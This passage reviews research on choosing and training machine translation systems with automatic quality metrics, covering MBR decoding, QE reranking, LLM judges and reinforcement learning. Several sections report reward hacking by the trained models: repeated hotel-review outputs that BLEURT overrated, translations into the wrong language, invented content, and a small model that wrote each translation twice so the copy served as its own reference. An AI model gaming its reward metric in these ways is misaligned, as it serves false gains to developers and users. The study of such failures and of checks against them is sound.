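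Other methods in the study did better. For "tuned" reranking, Fernandes and colleagues combined four QE metrics with the translation system's own probability, choosing weights that maximized COMET on separate data. Human ratings rose on all four test sets, significantly on two. In follow-up MQM annotations of the English-to-Russian output, tuned reranking reduced major errors from 239 to 141, while reranking with COMET-QE alone increased them to 254. MBR decoding with COMET also improved ratings significantly on two test sets. Optimizing toward COMET was therefore not harmful in itself, and the worst method relied on a single QE model with no other signal to correct it.

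### Using MBR decoding to find a metric's blind spots

If selection favours translations that a metric overrates, the selected translations should show which mistakes the metric penalises too little. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this idea to study COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between German and English, used different metrics to select among them, and examined the errors in the selected translations.

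In one German sentence, a musician named Green leaves a band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++, a variant of chrF, chose a translation with the correct year, but with COMET it chose one with 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples contained the correct number, so MBR decoding with COMET had chosen a translation whose number was an outlier, even though the method compares each candidate with the others.

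Amrhein and Sennrich then counted the wrong numbers across both translation directions, after removing false alarms such as "15:00" for "3 pm":

| Utility metric | Numbers wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET (2020), trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET (2021), trained on MQM | 16.6% |

The version trained on professional judgments did worst. Better human ratings in training evidently do not guarantee a metric that is safer to optimize. People's names suffered too. In English-to-German output, the names matched those in the reference with an F1 score of 70 for beam search but only 54 for the 2020 version of COMET and 53 for the 2021 version. (F1 combines the share of output names that are right with the share of reference names that the output includes.)

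Amrhein and Sennrich concluded that COMET gives numbers too little weight relative to everything else. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a translation with the wrong year can get the higher score if the rest of the sentence reads slightly better. COMET had seemed not to have this problem in an earlier WMT test, where it usually scored the correct translation higher when two translations differed mainly in a swapped number. Beam search seldom made these mistakes, so researchers who used COMET only to compare beam search systems were unlikely to notice the weakness.

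Retraining COMET on artificial examples of such errors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For names in English-to-German translation, the F1 score rose from 54 to 60, still 10 points below beam search.

### The 2024 study

By 2024 large language models had become strong translators, and it was unclear whether the earlier gains would carry over to them. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used a wide range of metrics to select translations, then scored each metric's selections with all the other metrics, using greedy decoding as the baseline.

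Gains were smaller on metrics less closely related to the one used to select the translations. MBR decoding with XCOMET-XXL raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 7.6 points and the score on XCOMET-XL, a smaller model of the same design, by 2.6. The score on COMET22, an older metric, fell by 0.2.

Human raters then applied MQM to 400 segments in each of six translation directions. A single rater scored every version of a given segment. Four of the directions were from English into Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam, languages on which metric developers have less data. An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding:

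| Direction | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15* | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.75* |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60* | 1.31* |
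| All segments | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77* | 1.27* |

Methods that used a single metric usually did worse than greedy decoding. Across all those the raters checked, greedy decoding had the lower penalty in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the difference was significant in six. No single-metric method was significantly better than greedy decoding in any translation direction. If there were no real differences, a 5% threshold would produce only about one significant result in 24 comparisons. AfriCOMET-QE, which was built for African languages, did significantly worse in Swahili.

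Human raters gave the translations chosen by XCOMET-XXL penalties of 2.74 for German and 3.04 for Chinese to English. Both were worse than the penalties for greedy decoding, the second significantly so. Quality therefore fell even though scores rose by 7.6 points on XCOMET-XXL and by 2.6 points on the smaller model in the same family. The COMET22 score fell slightly, which was the closest match to the raters' judgment.

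Kovacs and colleagues found that a metric distant from the one used to choose translations can still mislead, although COMET22's result might suggest that such a metric is a safe check. Raters gave the translations chosen by MetricX-QE worse scores than greedy ones, but MetricX, two sizes of XCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi all scored them as better. MetricX is closely related to MetricX-QE, but XCOMET and CometKiwi come from a different group of developers, so a shared origin can't explain all of the agreement. Kovacs and colleagues cite *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023), which describes translation models trained to estimate the quality of their own output, as an example of work that relied on a sufficiently distant metric being safe.

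### How two metrics missed an invented stock shortage

One Chinese segment shows a shared error. A customer has phoned a shop to ask whether an order has shipped. The next sentence means roughly that the seller said not yet and could ship it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this as "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater marked one minor fluency error.

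MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet but can send it that afternoon. The original contains nothing about stock. The rater gave this version 11 penalty points, 10 of them for accuracy. These are the metrics' scores for the two translations:

| Evaluator | Greedy translation | Invented shortage | Better score |
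|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.659 | 0.259 | Invented shortage |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.999 | 1.000 | Invented shortage |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.94 | Greedy |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.83 | 0.70 | Greedy |
| COMET22 | 0.74 | 0.68 | Greedy |

If a developer had selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET-XXL, the check would have passed. In the published example, XCOMET-XXL scored every translation of this segment between 0.997 and 1.000. Selection by XCOMET-XXL therefore depended on differences of a few thousandths, which gave almost no information about which candidate was best, and a tiny error could decide the outcome.

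The metrics that scored the bad translation lower all take the source as input. That alone can't explain their success, since XCOMET-XXL can use the source too. But MetricX, as used here for MBR decoding, compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that if many samples contain the same fluent but made-up content, such a metric will score it highly, as in the example of the cancelled train.

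### Why a mixture of metrics did better

The ensemble in the table, rankAvg:noNC, ranks the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and keeps the one with the best average rank. The suffix "noNC" means that it excludes metrics whose licences forbid commercial use, including XCOMET and CometKiwi. Across all segments, the ensemble reduced the penalty from 1.52 to 1.27, a highly significant improvement, and it beat greedy decoding in every translation direction. For the seller's reply, it chose an accurate but clumsily punctuated translation.

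Averaging helps because a candidate has to score well on metrics that make different mistakes. In the selection model, if four metrics have independent errors, each with the same variance as quality, averaging their scores cuts the inflated share from 50% to 20%. If all four make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce it.

Two ensembles in the human ratings provide a good test of this explanation. One first kept the 32 candidates that MetricX-QE scored best and then applied MBR decoding with MetricX. Its penalty was 1.53, practically the same as for greedy decoding. The other used the same two steps with a wider mixture of metrics, and its penalty was 1.27. So the improvement came from combining different metrics, not merely from using more than one. Lexical metrics contributed little, since a version of rankAvg:noNC without them had a penalty of 1.28.

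This makes an ensemble a good way to choose translations, but the metrics in it can no longer serve as held-out checks. A developer who includes every available metric has none left for checking.

### Do exhausted fluency gains explain the conflict?

Kovacs and colleagues offer an explanation for why their result differs from the earlier ones. Metrics are good at detecting fluent text, and older systems often produced awkward sentences, so choosing translations by metric score used to help. Modern language models already write fluently, so the benefit is smaller, and the harm from metrics scoring fluent but inaccurate translations highly now outweighs it.

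When MBR decoding used MetricX to choose translations, average accuracy penalties from human raters rose from 0.80 to 0.98, while fluency penalties barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30. Penalties for style, terminology and local convention fell from 0.43 to 0.30, which was not enough to offset the loss of accuracy. The accuracy loss was larger in Chinese-to-English translation, where accuracy penalties rose from 1.72 to 2.57 while fluency penalties fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

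The earlier data fit less well with the idea that the gains come only from fluency and style, because selection in 2021 also improved accuracy. Freitag and colleagues counted major errors in English-to-German translation and found that MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced awkward style from 66 cases to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7. The largest reduction was in terminology unsuited to the context, from 151 to 98. In German-to-English translation, mistranslations fell from 33 to 23, more than any other listed category. An adequate explanation also has to account for why selection now makes accuracy worse.

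More broadly, the selection model suggests that as a system improves, its candidates become more alike in every respect, including accuracy, so the metric's errors increasingly determine which one is selected. This can remove most of the gain over a random sample and make the selected translation worse than the output of greedy decoding, a stronger baseline. The raters in the 2024 study did not score random samples, so their results can't show whether selecting by metric score gave a small gain over sampling or actually favored bad translations.

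Different metrics could also be responsible. The raters never judged output selected by BLEURT, the metric that produced the best result in 2021. To estimate how it would have done, Kovacs and colleagues correlated several metrics with the MQM scores and found no sign that BLEURT would have been much better. But they could do this only for translations that people had rated, most of which had already been chosen over other candidates. They also compared news, user reviews, social media posts, speech and product manuals, and found no clear pattern by subject matter.

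The study has other limits. All the candidates came from one language model, now several generations old. Only one person rated each segment, so a rater's harshness cancels out when methods are compared, but their personal tastes do not. The metrics scored one segment at a time, while raters of the German and Chinese data could read the surrounding document. They could see, for example, the customer's question about shipping, which made it clear what "not yet" referred to. Missing context may therefore explain some of the disagreement between metrics and raters, and a metric that reads whole documents could partly fix this.

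None of this undermines the finding that six learned evaluators gave high scores to translations that people rated worse. The claim that selecting translations by a single metric no longer helps is less certain, and later work with different models found large gains.

### Selecting from 1,024 candidates

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, tested how far reranking can go when a developer spends much more computing power on it. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and let the 2022 CometKiwi choose among as many as 1,024 translations. To limit metric interference they scored the winners with other learned metrics and with BLEU and chrF++. Four bilingual annotators also gave ESA ratings, from 0 to 100, to 50 English-to-Japanese segments:

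| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection by a single QE model produced large gains. They don't necessarily contradict the 2024 study, because the baseline here is one random sample rather than greedy decoding. Random samples from a small model can be very poor, and much of the improvement may come from avoiding them. The two strongest models gained least, as expected under the selection model if their samples vary less in quality. With only 50 segments and no reported margins of error, the gain of about 5 points for the largest model is much less certain than the gain of 23 for the second smallest.

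Lexical metrics were again misleading. Annotators rated the selected output of the 7-billion-parameter model well above a single sample from the 14-billion-parameter model, but a smaller model with 1,024 candidates never scored higher than a larger one with a single sample on BLEU or chrF++.

English-to-Icelandic translation failed in the opposite way. As the number of candidates grew, scores on all the learned metrics rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the first sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 64 samples was still garbled and scored 0.36. The best of 1,024 was in Chinese, apart from its first two letters, and scored 0.80.

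CometKiwi apparently gave high scores to good translations into the wrong language. Such translations must be rare, or they would have appeared in smaller samples, but among 1,024 candidates even a rare one can appear and get the top score. With heavy-tailed errors like this, the very highest score is a bad sign. The held-out learned metrics did not detect the problem, even with Icelandic references. The word-counting metrics did, because a Chinese sentence shares almost no words with an Icelandic one, and a simple language detector would have detected it too.

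In Icelandic, the fall in BLEU and chrF++ reflected a real failure, whereas in 2021 BLEU fell sharply even though the translations improved. When learned and lexical metrics diverge, a developer has good reason to read some of the translations but can't tell from the scores alone which metrics are right.

### Letting a language model compare candidates in pairs

By 2026 some teams had replaced trained metrics with LLM judges for choosing translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, which generates eight translations by repeatedly asking a model to improve its last attempt. An LLM judge then compares every pair, and the system chooses the translation with the best record.

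LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge sees each pair in both orders. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If S[i, j] is the verdict on translation i when it comes first and j second, then

score of i = Σ S[i, j] − Σ S[j, i]

where both sums run over all the other translations j. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every candidate a score of 0. Position still matters in practice, though much less with newer models. On English-to-Chinese pairs, swapping the order changed the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% of the time and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash 14% of the time.

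To compare this method with QE reranking, Wu and colleagues took about 200 English source texts for each of two target languages from the 2025 competition. For each text they drew eight translations by different systems, which people had already rated with ESA. The correlation measures how well a method's ranking of the eight matches the human one, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for chance:

| Method | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
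|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| MetricX-24 (XL) | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 1.6 | 2.2 |

On this test the older CometKiwi did little better than chance, although the same model had produced large gains in English-to-Japanese reranking a year earlier. The tasks differ considerably. Tan and colleagues reranked samples from models that often translated badly, whereas this test used whole paragraphs translated by competition entrants, including some of the best systems of 2025. Some entrants may also have used CometKiwi or MetricX to choose their output. If so, they would have tended to submit translations that the metrics overrate, which would make the metrics look worse here than on translations chosen without them.

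Pairwise judging was clearly better but still far from reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the translation people had rated highest in 20% of the Chinese cases and 36% of the Russian ones, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A judge with this much error can still inflate a gain, particularly if all eight candidates come from the same system and differ less than these did.

The final entry used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge translations generated by both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which added the risk that the judge would favour its own. The ranking test can't show whether it does, because that test involved other systems' output. Human raters would have to compare the chosen translations with ones the judge had passed over.

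## Training translation systems on metric scores

Unlike choosing among finished translations, training on metric scores changes the system itself, so that its ordinary output scores well without a selection step. This avoids sampling hundreds of candidates for every sentence, but the metric's mistakes can build up from one round of training to the next.

Suppose a system makes a certain mistake in 1% of its translations, and the metric always scores translations with the mistake above those without it. If the system samples eight candidates per sentence, the mistake appears in at least one of them for about 8% of sentences, and a candidate with the mistake scores highest. A system that perfectly imitated the highest-scoring candidates would then make the mistake 8% of the time. After another round the figure would be 47%, and after a third 99%. Real training is slower because a model doesn't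 fully learn from its examples in one round, but a mistake too rare to notice at the start can still become common.

### How a score changes the weights

The main methods all generate several candidate translations of a sentence and score them, but they use the scores differently.

Minimum risk training (MRT) maximizes the average score, with each candidate weighted by how likely the system is to produce it:

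expected score = Σ p(y) · R(y)

Here R(y) is the metric's score for candidate y, and p(y) is the system's probability for it, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected score is 0.68. Training makes the first candidate less likely because it scores below 0.68, and makes the other two more likely because they score above it.

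Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) uses best-of-N selection to produce training data. It keeps only the highest-scoring candidate for each sentence and trains the system on it as if a human translator had written it. The fine-tuned system then generates new candidates.

DPO uses pairs, each with a higher-scoring translation y₊ and a lower-scoring one y₋. If p is the probability under the system in training and p₀ the probability under the starting model, then

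loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

The loss falls as the ratio p(y₊)/p(y₋) rises relative to its value under the starting model, p₀, and β controls how far the ratio has to rise. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) leaves out p₀ and adds the term −log p(y₊), which falls as the system assigns the better translation a higher probability.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. It samples a group of outputs for one source and turns each reward into an advantage:

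advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely. Rewards of −4, −3, −3 and −2 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do rewards of −3.02, −3.00, −3.00 and −2.98. GRPO therefore trains as strongly on these small score differences as on the large ones, even when the candidates are almost equally good and the differences are mostly metric error.

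### A large fall in BLEU without visible harm

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether training on BLEURT improves translations or only teaches a system to fool the metric. They used a cheaper relative of MRT that takes ten candidates and widens the gap in probability between the best and the worst. Four systems translated into English:

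| Source language | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

The Japanese system lost 8 BLEU points. Its new translations differed from the old ones by an average of about 12 words, in sentences of about 26 words. Using a reference translation, crowd workers compared the old and new output for every source language except Romanian. For Japanese, they split almost evenly. They preferred the new translations on adequacy (relevance to the original meaning) in 26% of cases and the old ones in 29%, and they slightly favored the new ones on fluency and coverage (leaving nothing out).

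Across the three languages, coverage was the only criterion on which the BLEURT-trained systems never lost overall, with 23% wins and 17% losses. Shu and colleagues called this a clear sign of improvement, but with at most 150 comparisons, the lead amounts to about nine sentences and could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that BLEU can fall by more than a quarter without raters noticing a loss of quality. A fall in a lexical metric is therefore no better proof of inflation after training than after MBR decoding.

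### Universal translations

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training (MRT) to train systems in six translation directions on one metric at a time, and tracked all the other metrics. When they trained an English-to-German system on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became strongly negative.

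The system had learned to ignore the source. For 689 of 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same slightly garbled German hotel review praising the location and staff, and for another 386 it produced a nearly identical one. BLEURT scored the first review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues traced the text to the training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews. This made such sentences easy for the system to produce, and BLEURT did not penalize them.

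The target language probably explains the difference from the 2021 result. Shu and colleagues translated only into English. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT, scores on COMET and UniTE, another learned metric, also rose in all three directions into English. The severe failures occurred in translation out of English. The two teams also used different versions of BLEURT, so language may not be the whole explanation. Still, evidence that a metric is a safe reward in one language doesn't show that it is safe in another.

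Yan and colleagues kept the version of each system that scored highest on the metric it was trained on, which made the problem worse. That version came after 5,750 training steps for BLEURT and 550 for COMET. Developers who stop training when the target evaluator's score peaks may select the version of their system whose score is most inflated.

This failure was easy to detect with other metrics because they didn't share it. When Yan and colleagues trained on COMET instead, COMET rose by 13% and UniTE by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. COMET and UniTE are built on the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base tend to move together. They also warned that their method can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of the COMET gain reflected better translations.

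Two remedies stopped the collapse. One was to mix MRT with ordinary training on human translations, weighted roughly equally. The other was to train on BLEURT together with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word vectors.

### Rising reward, falling quality

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used RAFT to train translation systems on QE scores. For one Chinese source sentence, two faulty outputs scored higher than a correct English translation. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60 and a translation into German scored 4.58.

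Such errors stayed rare through the early and middle phases of training and then surged. The reward kept rising throughout. BLEURT, which played no part in the training, fell at some point in three of the four settings that He and colleagues plotted for one QE model. The worst case was a 1.3-billion-parameter system trained with little translated text:

| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
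|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

He et al. trained translation systems using a quality estimation (QE) model as the reward, and the average COMET score rose by 2.4 points. When they read the outputs, they found many translations in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET did not detect the problem because it resembles the QE model. COMET also fell in two of the four translation directions, which the average did not show.

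He et al. penalized any candidate in the wrong language or with an implausible ratio of output length to source length. With these penalties, the same system gained 6.6 BLEURT points instead of losing 18.0. They note that the penalties don't catch invented content of normal length.

They then asked professional translators to compare the corrected system with the one before QE training. The translators judged it better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures come from a larger model trained on plenty of data, where plain RAFT had already raised average BLEURT by 2 to 3 points. The translators did not rate the Ukrainian and Czech systems, where the inflation was greatest and the penalties made the most difference.

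### Conflicting results on preference pairs

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a test for metric bias in which the researchers rebuilt their preference pairs using only CometKiwi-XXL or only XCOMET and retrained the system each time. Scores rose by similar amounts on all the metrics whichever one had chosen the pairs, and the researchers took this as evidence of better translations. But the two metrics come from the same family, and in the 2024 decoding study by Kovacs and colleagues, selecting translations with XCOMET-XXL raised scores on the smaller version of that metric while raters judged the translations worse.

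Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, found that contrastive preference optimization (CPO) consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on the metric used to choose the preference pairs. Its results on other metrics were unstable, and neural and lexical metrics were especially likely to give conflicting results.

Pairs built only from the system's own translations worked about as well as pairs that included several other systems' output, and gave more consistent results across metrics. This may be because, when candidates come from different systems, the metric may score one system's style higher, and the system trained with CPO then learns that style along with any real improvement.

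### MO-GRPO and the dominant reward

Reinforcement learning can also fail because of how it combines several rewards. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese, using BLEURT and a readability score as rewards.

Standard GRPO adds the rewards before computing the advantage, so the reward that varies more has more influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the second reward and 0.20 with the first. MO-GRPO computes an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, which brings both correlations to 0.71.

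Readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores, so standard GRPO mostly trained for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese at all. Asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it returned simplified English instead, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability. This English text still had a BLEURT score of 0.57 against a Japanese reference. The MO-GRPO output, which was in Japanese but garbled "working from home" into "work from home work", scored only 0.12 higher, at 0.69.

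For English-to-Chinese translation with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Ichihara and colleagues counted the outputs that a language detector did not identify as Chinese:

| Training | Not Chinese | Not Chinese, with penalty | GPT-4o-mini prefers it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% |

The last column shows results from training without the penalty. When the readability reward included a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text, GPT-4o-mini preferred GRPO's output 71.5% of the time and MO-GRPO's output 74.0% of the time, each compared with the starting model's. So a simple language check achieved most of what the new algorithm, MO-GRPO, did.

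This failure is weak evidence against using learned metrics as rewards, because the system was exploiting the readability score. BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62 under GRPO, and that drop was a warning sign even though BLEURT was part of the reward.

When Ichihara and colleagues used MO-GRPO to train a Qwen model to translate into Japanese, BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's in 88.8% of cases. Either the translations improved in ways that neither reward measured, or the judge was responding to something other than quality. The study included no human evaluation that could show which.

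### Training on MetricX alone

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation between languages with little translated text. They had only untranslated sentences, so the reward had to be a QE score. They chose the largest version of MetricX-24 and reversed its sign, so that scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). They then used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

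With MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. When MetricX scores without a reference, it receives the source and the output but not the language the user asked for. In one example, the user asked for an English sentence to be translated into Chinese, and the system produced Korean. MetricX scored the output −2.36, which amounts to a couple of minor errors. XCOMET, which wasn't part of the reward, scored it 97.9 out of 100. Checking with a second learned metric from a different developer would therefore have seemed to confirm the false gain.

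Output left in English could score even better. A sentence about the founder of the doorbell company Ring should also have been translated into Chinese, but an English paraphrase of it scored −0.66. A paraphrase in the same language can easily keep all of the meaning, and a QE score depends mostly on whether the meaning is kept.

#### The translation that supplied its own reference

In preliminary experiments, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, learned from training on MetricX alone to write every translation twice, with a label announcing the Chinese translation in between.

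Liu and colleagues attribute this to the metric's hybrid design. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 to work both with and without a human reference. Developers supply everything as one continuous text, in one of two forms:

- source, translation
- source, translation, reference

When the output contains the translation twice, the metric receives the source, the translation and the translation again. This input has the form of the second case, so the second copy in effect serves as a reference that the translation matches perfectly. XCOMET has a similar design and gave one such output 90 out of 100, although the output mistranslated USA Gymnastics as a general sports association.

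The explanation fits the form of the outputs well, and scoring the same translations with and without the second copy would test it directly. The larger models never learned the trick, so it's unclear how general the danger is. A developer could remove the danger by giving the metric the reference as a separate input, or by deleting repeated text before scoring.

#### Language identification and word alignment

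Liu and colleagues' corrected method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. The first is GlotLID, a language detector that covers more than 1,600 languages. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Before GlotLID runs, a companion program removes passages in a different language from the rest of the output, because GlotLID alone often missed mixed-language outputs.

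The second check matches words. A multilingual model turns each word of the source and the translation into a vector, and two words count as aligned if each is a close match for the other. Precision is the share of translated words that have a partner in the source, and recall is the share of source words that have a partner in the translation. The alignment score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

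Invented words lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Suppose a source has 10 words, and 8 of them have partners in the translation. If the translation also has 10 words, F1 is 0.80. If the system adds a clause that brings the translation to 16 words, precision falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.62. WALAR multiplies F1 by 20 before adding it to the MetricX score, so this drop lowers the combined score by 3.7 points, almost as much as a major error.

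Liu and colleagues added the checks one at a time. In their evaluation, XCOMET had access to a human reference, and any translation in the wrong language automatically got its lowest score. The metric spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. Its column and XCOMET's cover translation out of seven languages:

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
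| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The third row would have misled a developer who relied on learned metrics. With the language problem fixed, the XCOMET score was 5 points above the starting model's and slightly above WALAR's. But spBLEU had fallen by more than 3 points, and the translations were about 27% longer than the references. The drop in spBLEU and the extra length both suggest padding, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

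The same conflict appeared when Liu and colleagues varied the weight on word alignment. As they raised it from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX and XCOMET scores got slightly worse. They chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more, and they had also used spBLEU to decide which translation directions to train on. These choices were reasonable, but they mean that spBLEU is no longer a fully held-out check.

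#### What WALAR's human raters found

Liu and colleagues then had native speakers compare translations by the original LLaMAX and the WALAR version, in random order. From English to Kannada, the raters preferred WALAR in 51% of cases, saw no difference in 39% and preferred the original in the remaining 10%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42%, saw no difference in 34% and preferred the original in 24%.

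This supports a real gain in both directions, though the gain is much clearer in Kannada. For the rest of the 1,414 directions evaluated, the evidence comes from metrics and from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge whose average score rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. The raters also saw only the finished method, not the version with the language check but no word alignment, so the case against that version still depends on spBLEU and length.

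### Checks for wrong language, copying and length

The most dramatic failures of training are among the easiest to detect, and the checks need no model of translation quality.

A language detector would have caught the failures in the He, MO-GRPO and WALAR experiments. Detectors are less reliable on mixed-language text and possibly on closely related languages. Liu and colleagues' examples include Portuguese in place of Spanish and Slovak in place of Polish. He and colleagues warn that detectors are also unreliable for languages with extremely little data, where developers are most tempted to train on QE scores.

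Copying takes several forms. A detector usually catches text left in the source language, and a search for long repeated strings catches a translation written twice. To find universal translations, a developer has to look across the whole test set. Yan and colleagues used entropy for this. If f is the share of outputs that consist of a particular sentence, then

entropy = −Σ f · log₂ f

If 3,003 outputs are all different, their entropy is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The human references had that entropy, while the BLEURT-trained system's outputs had an entropy of only 6.58. Simply listing the most frequent outputs would also have revealed the hotel reviews.

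Length is most useful as a per-sentence ratio, because averages can hide opposite errors. A system that doubles the length of half its translations and cuts the rest to almost nothing could have a normal average length. Even per-sentence ratios reveal only severe padding or omission, and word alignment is more sensitive.

These checks are less useful once they are part of the reward. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both to penalize wrong-language outputs and to count the ones that remained. Ichihara and colleagues likewise used one detector for both purposes. A system trained this way could learn to produce text that the detector misclassifies, and the reported rate would still look good. Neither study shows signs of this, but counting with a second detector would take almost no extra work.

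A translation can pass every check and still be inaccurate. In the 2024 decoding study, MetricX and XCOMET gave better scores to the translation with the invented stock shortage, which was in the right language, contained no copied text and had a normal length.

### Gains that human evaluation supported

Two studies found that training on preference pairs chosen by a metric led to improvements that people could confirm. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) trained a 500-million-parameter system that translates English into 30 languages. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to translate with and without the preceding text.

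| | Direct Quality Optimization | Cross-Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Metric that chooses the pairs | CometKiwi, without a reference | COMET, with a human reference |
| Candidates per source sentence | 65 | 4 |
| Training loss | DPO | CPO, plus pairs that compare translations with and without context |
| New candidates during training | Yes, in each of five rounds | No |
| Human evaluation | MQM error marking | 200 cases, to validate an LLM judge |

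Direct Quality Optimization optimizes more strongly against its metric. Each round takes 8,000 English sentences and, for each one, generates 64 sampled translations and one greedy translation. The translation with the highest CometKiwi score becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is picked at random from those that score at least 0.005 lower, a margin meant to exclude differences too small to trust.

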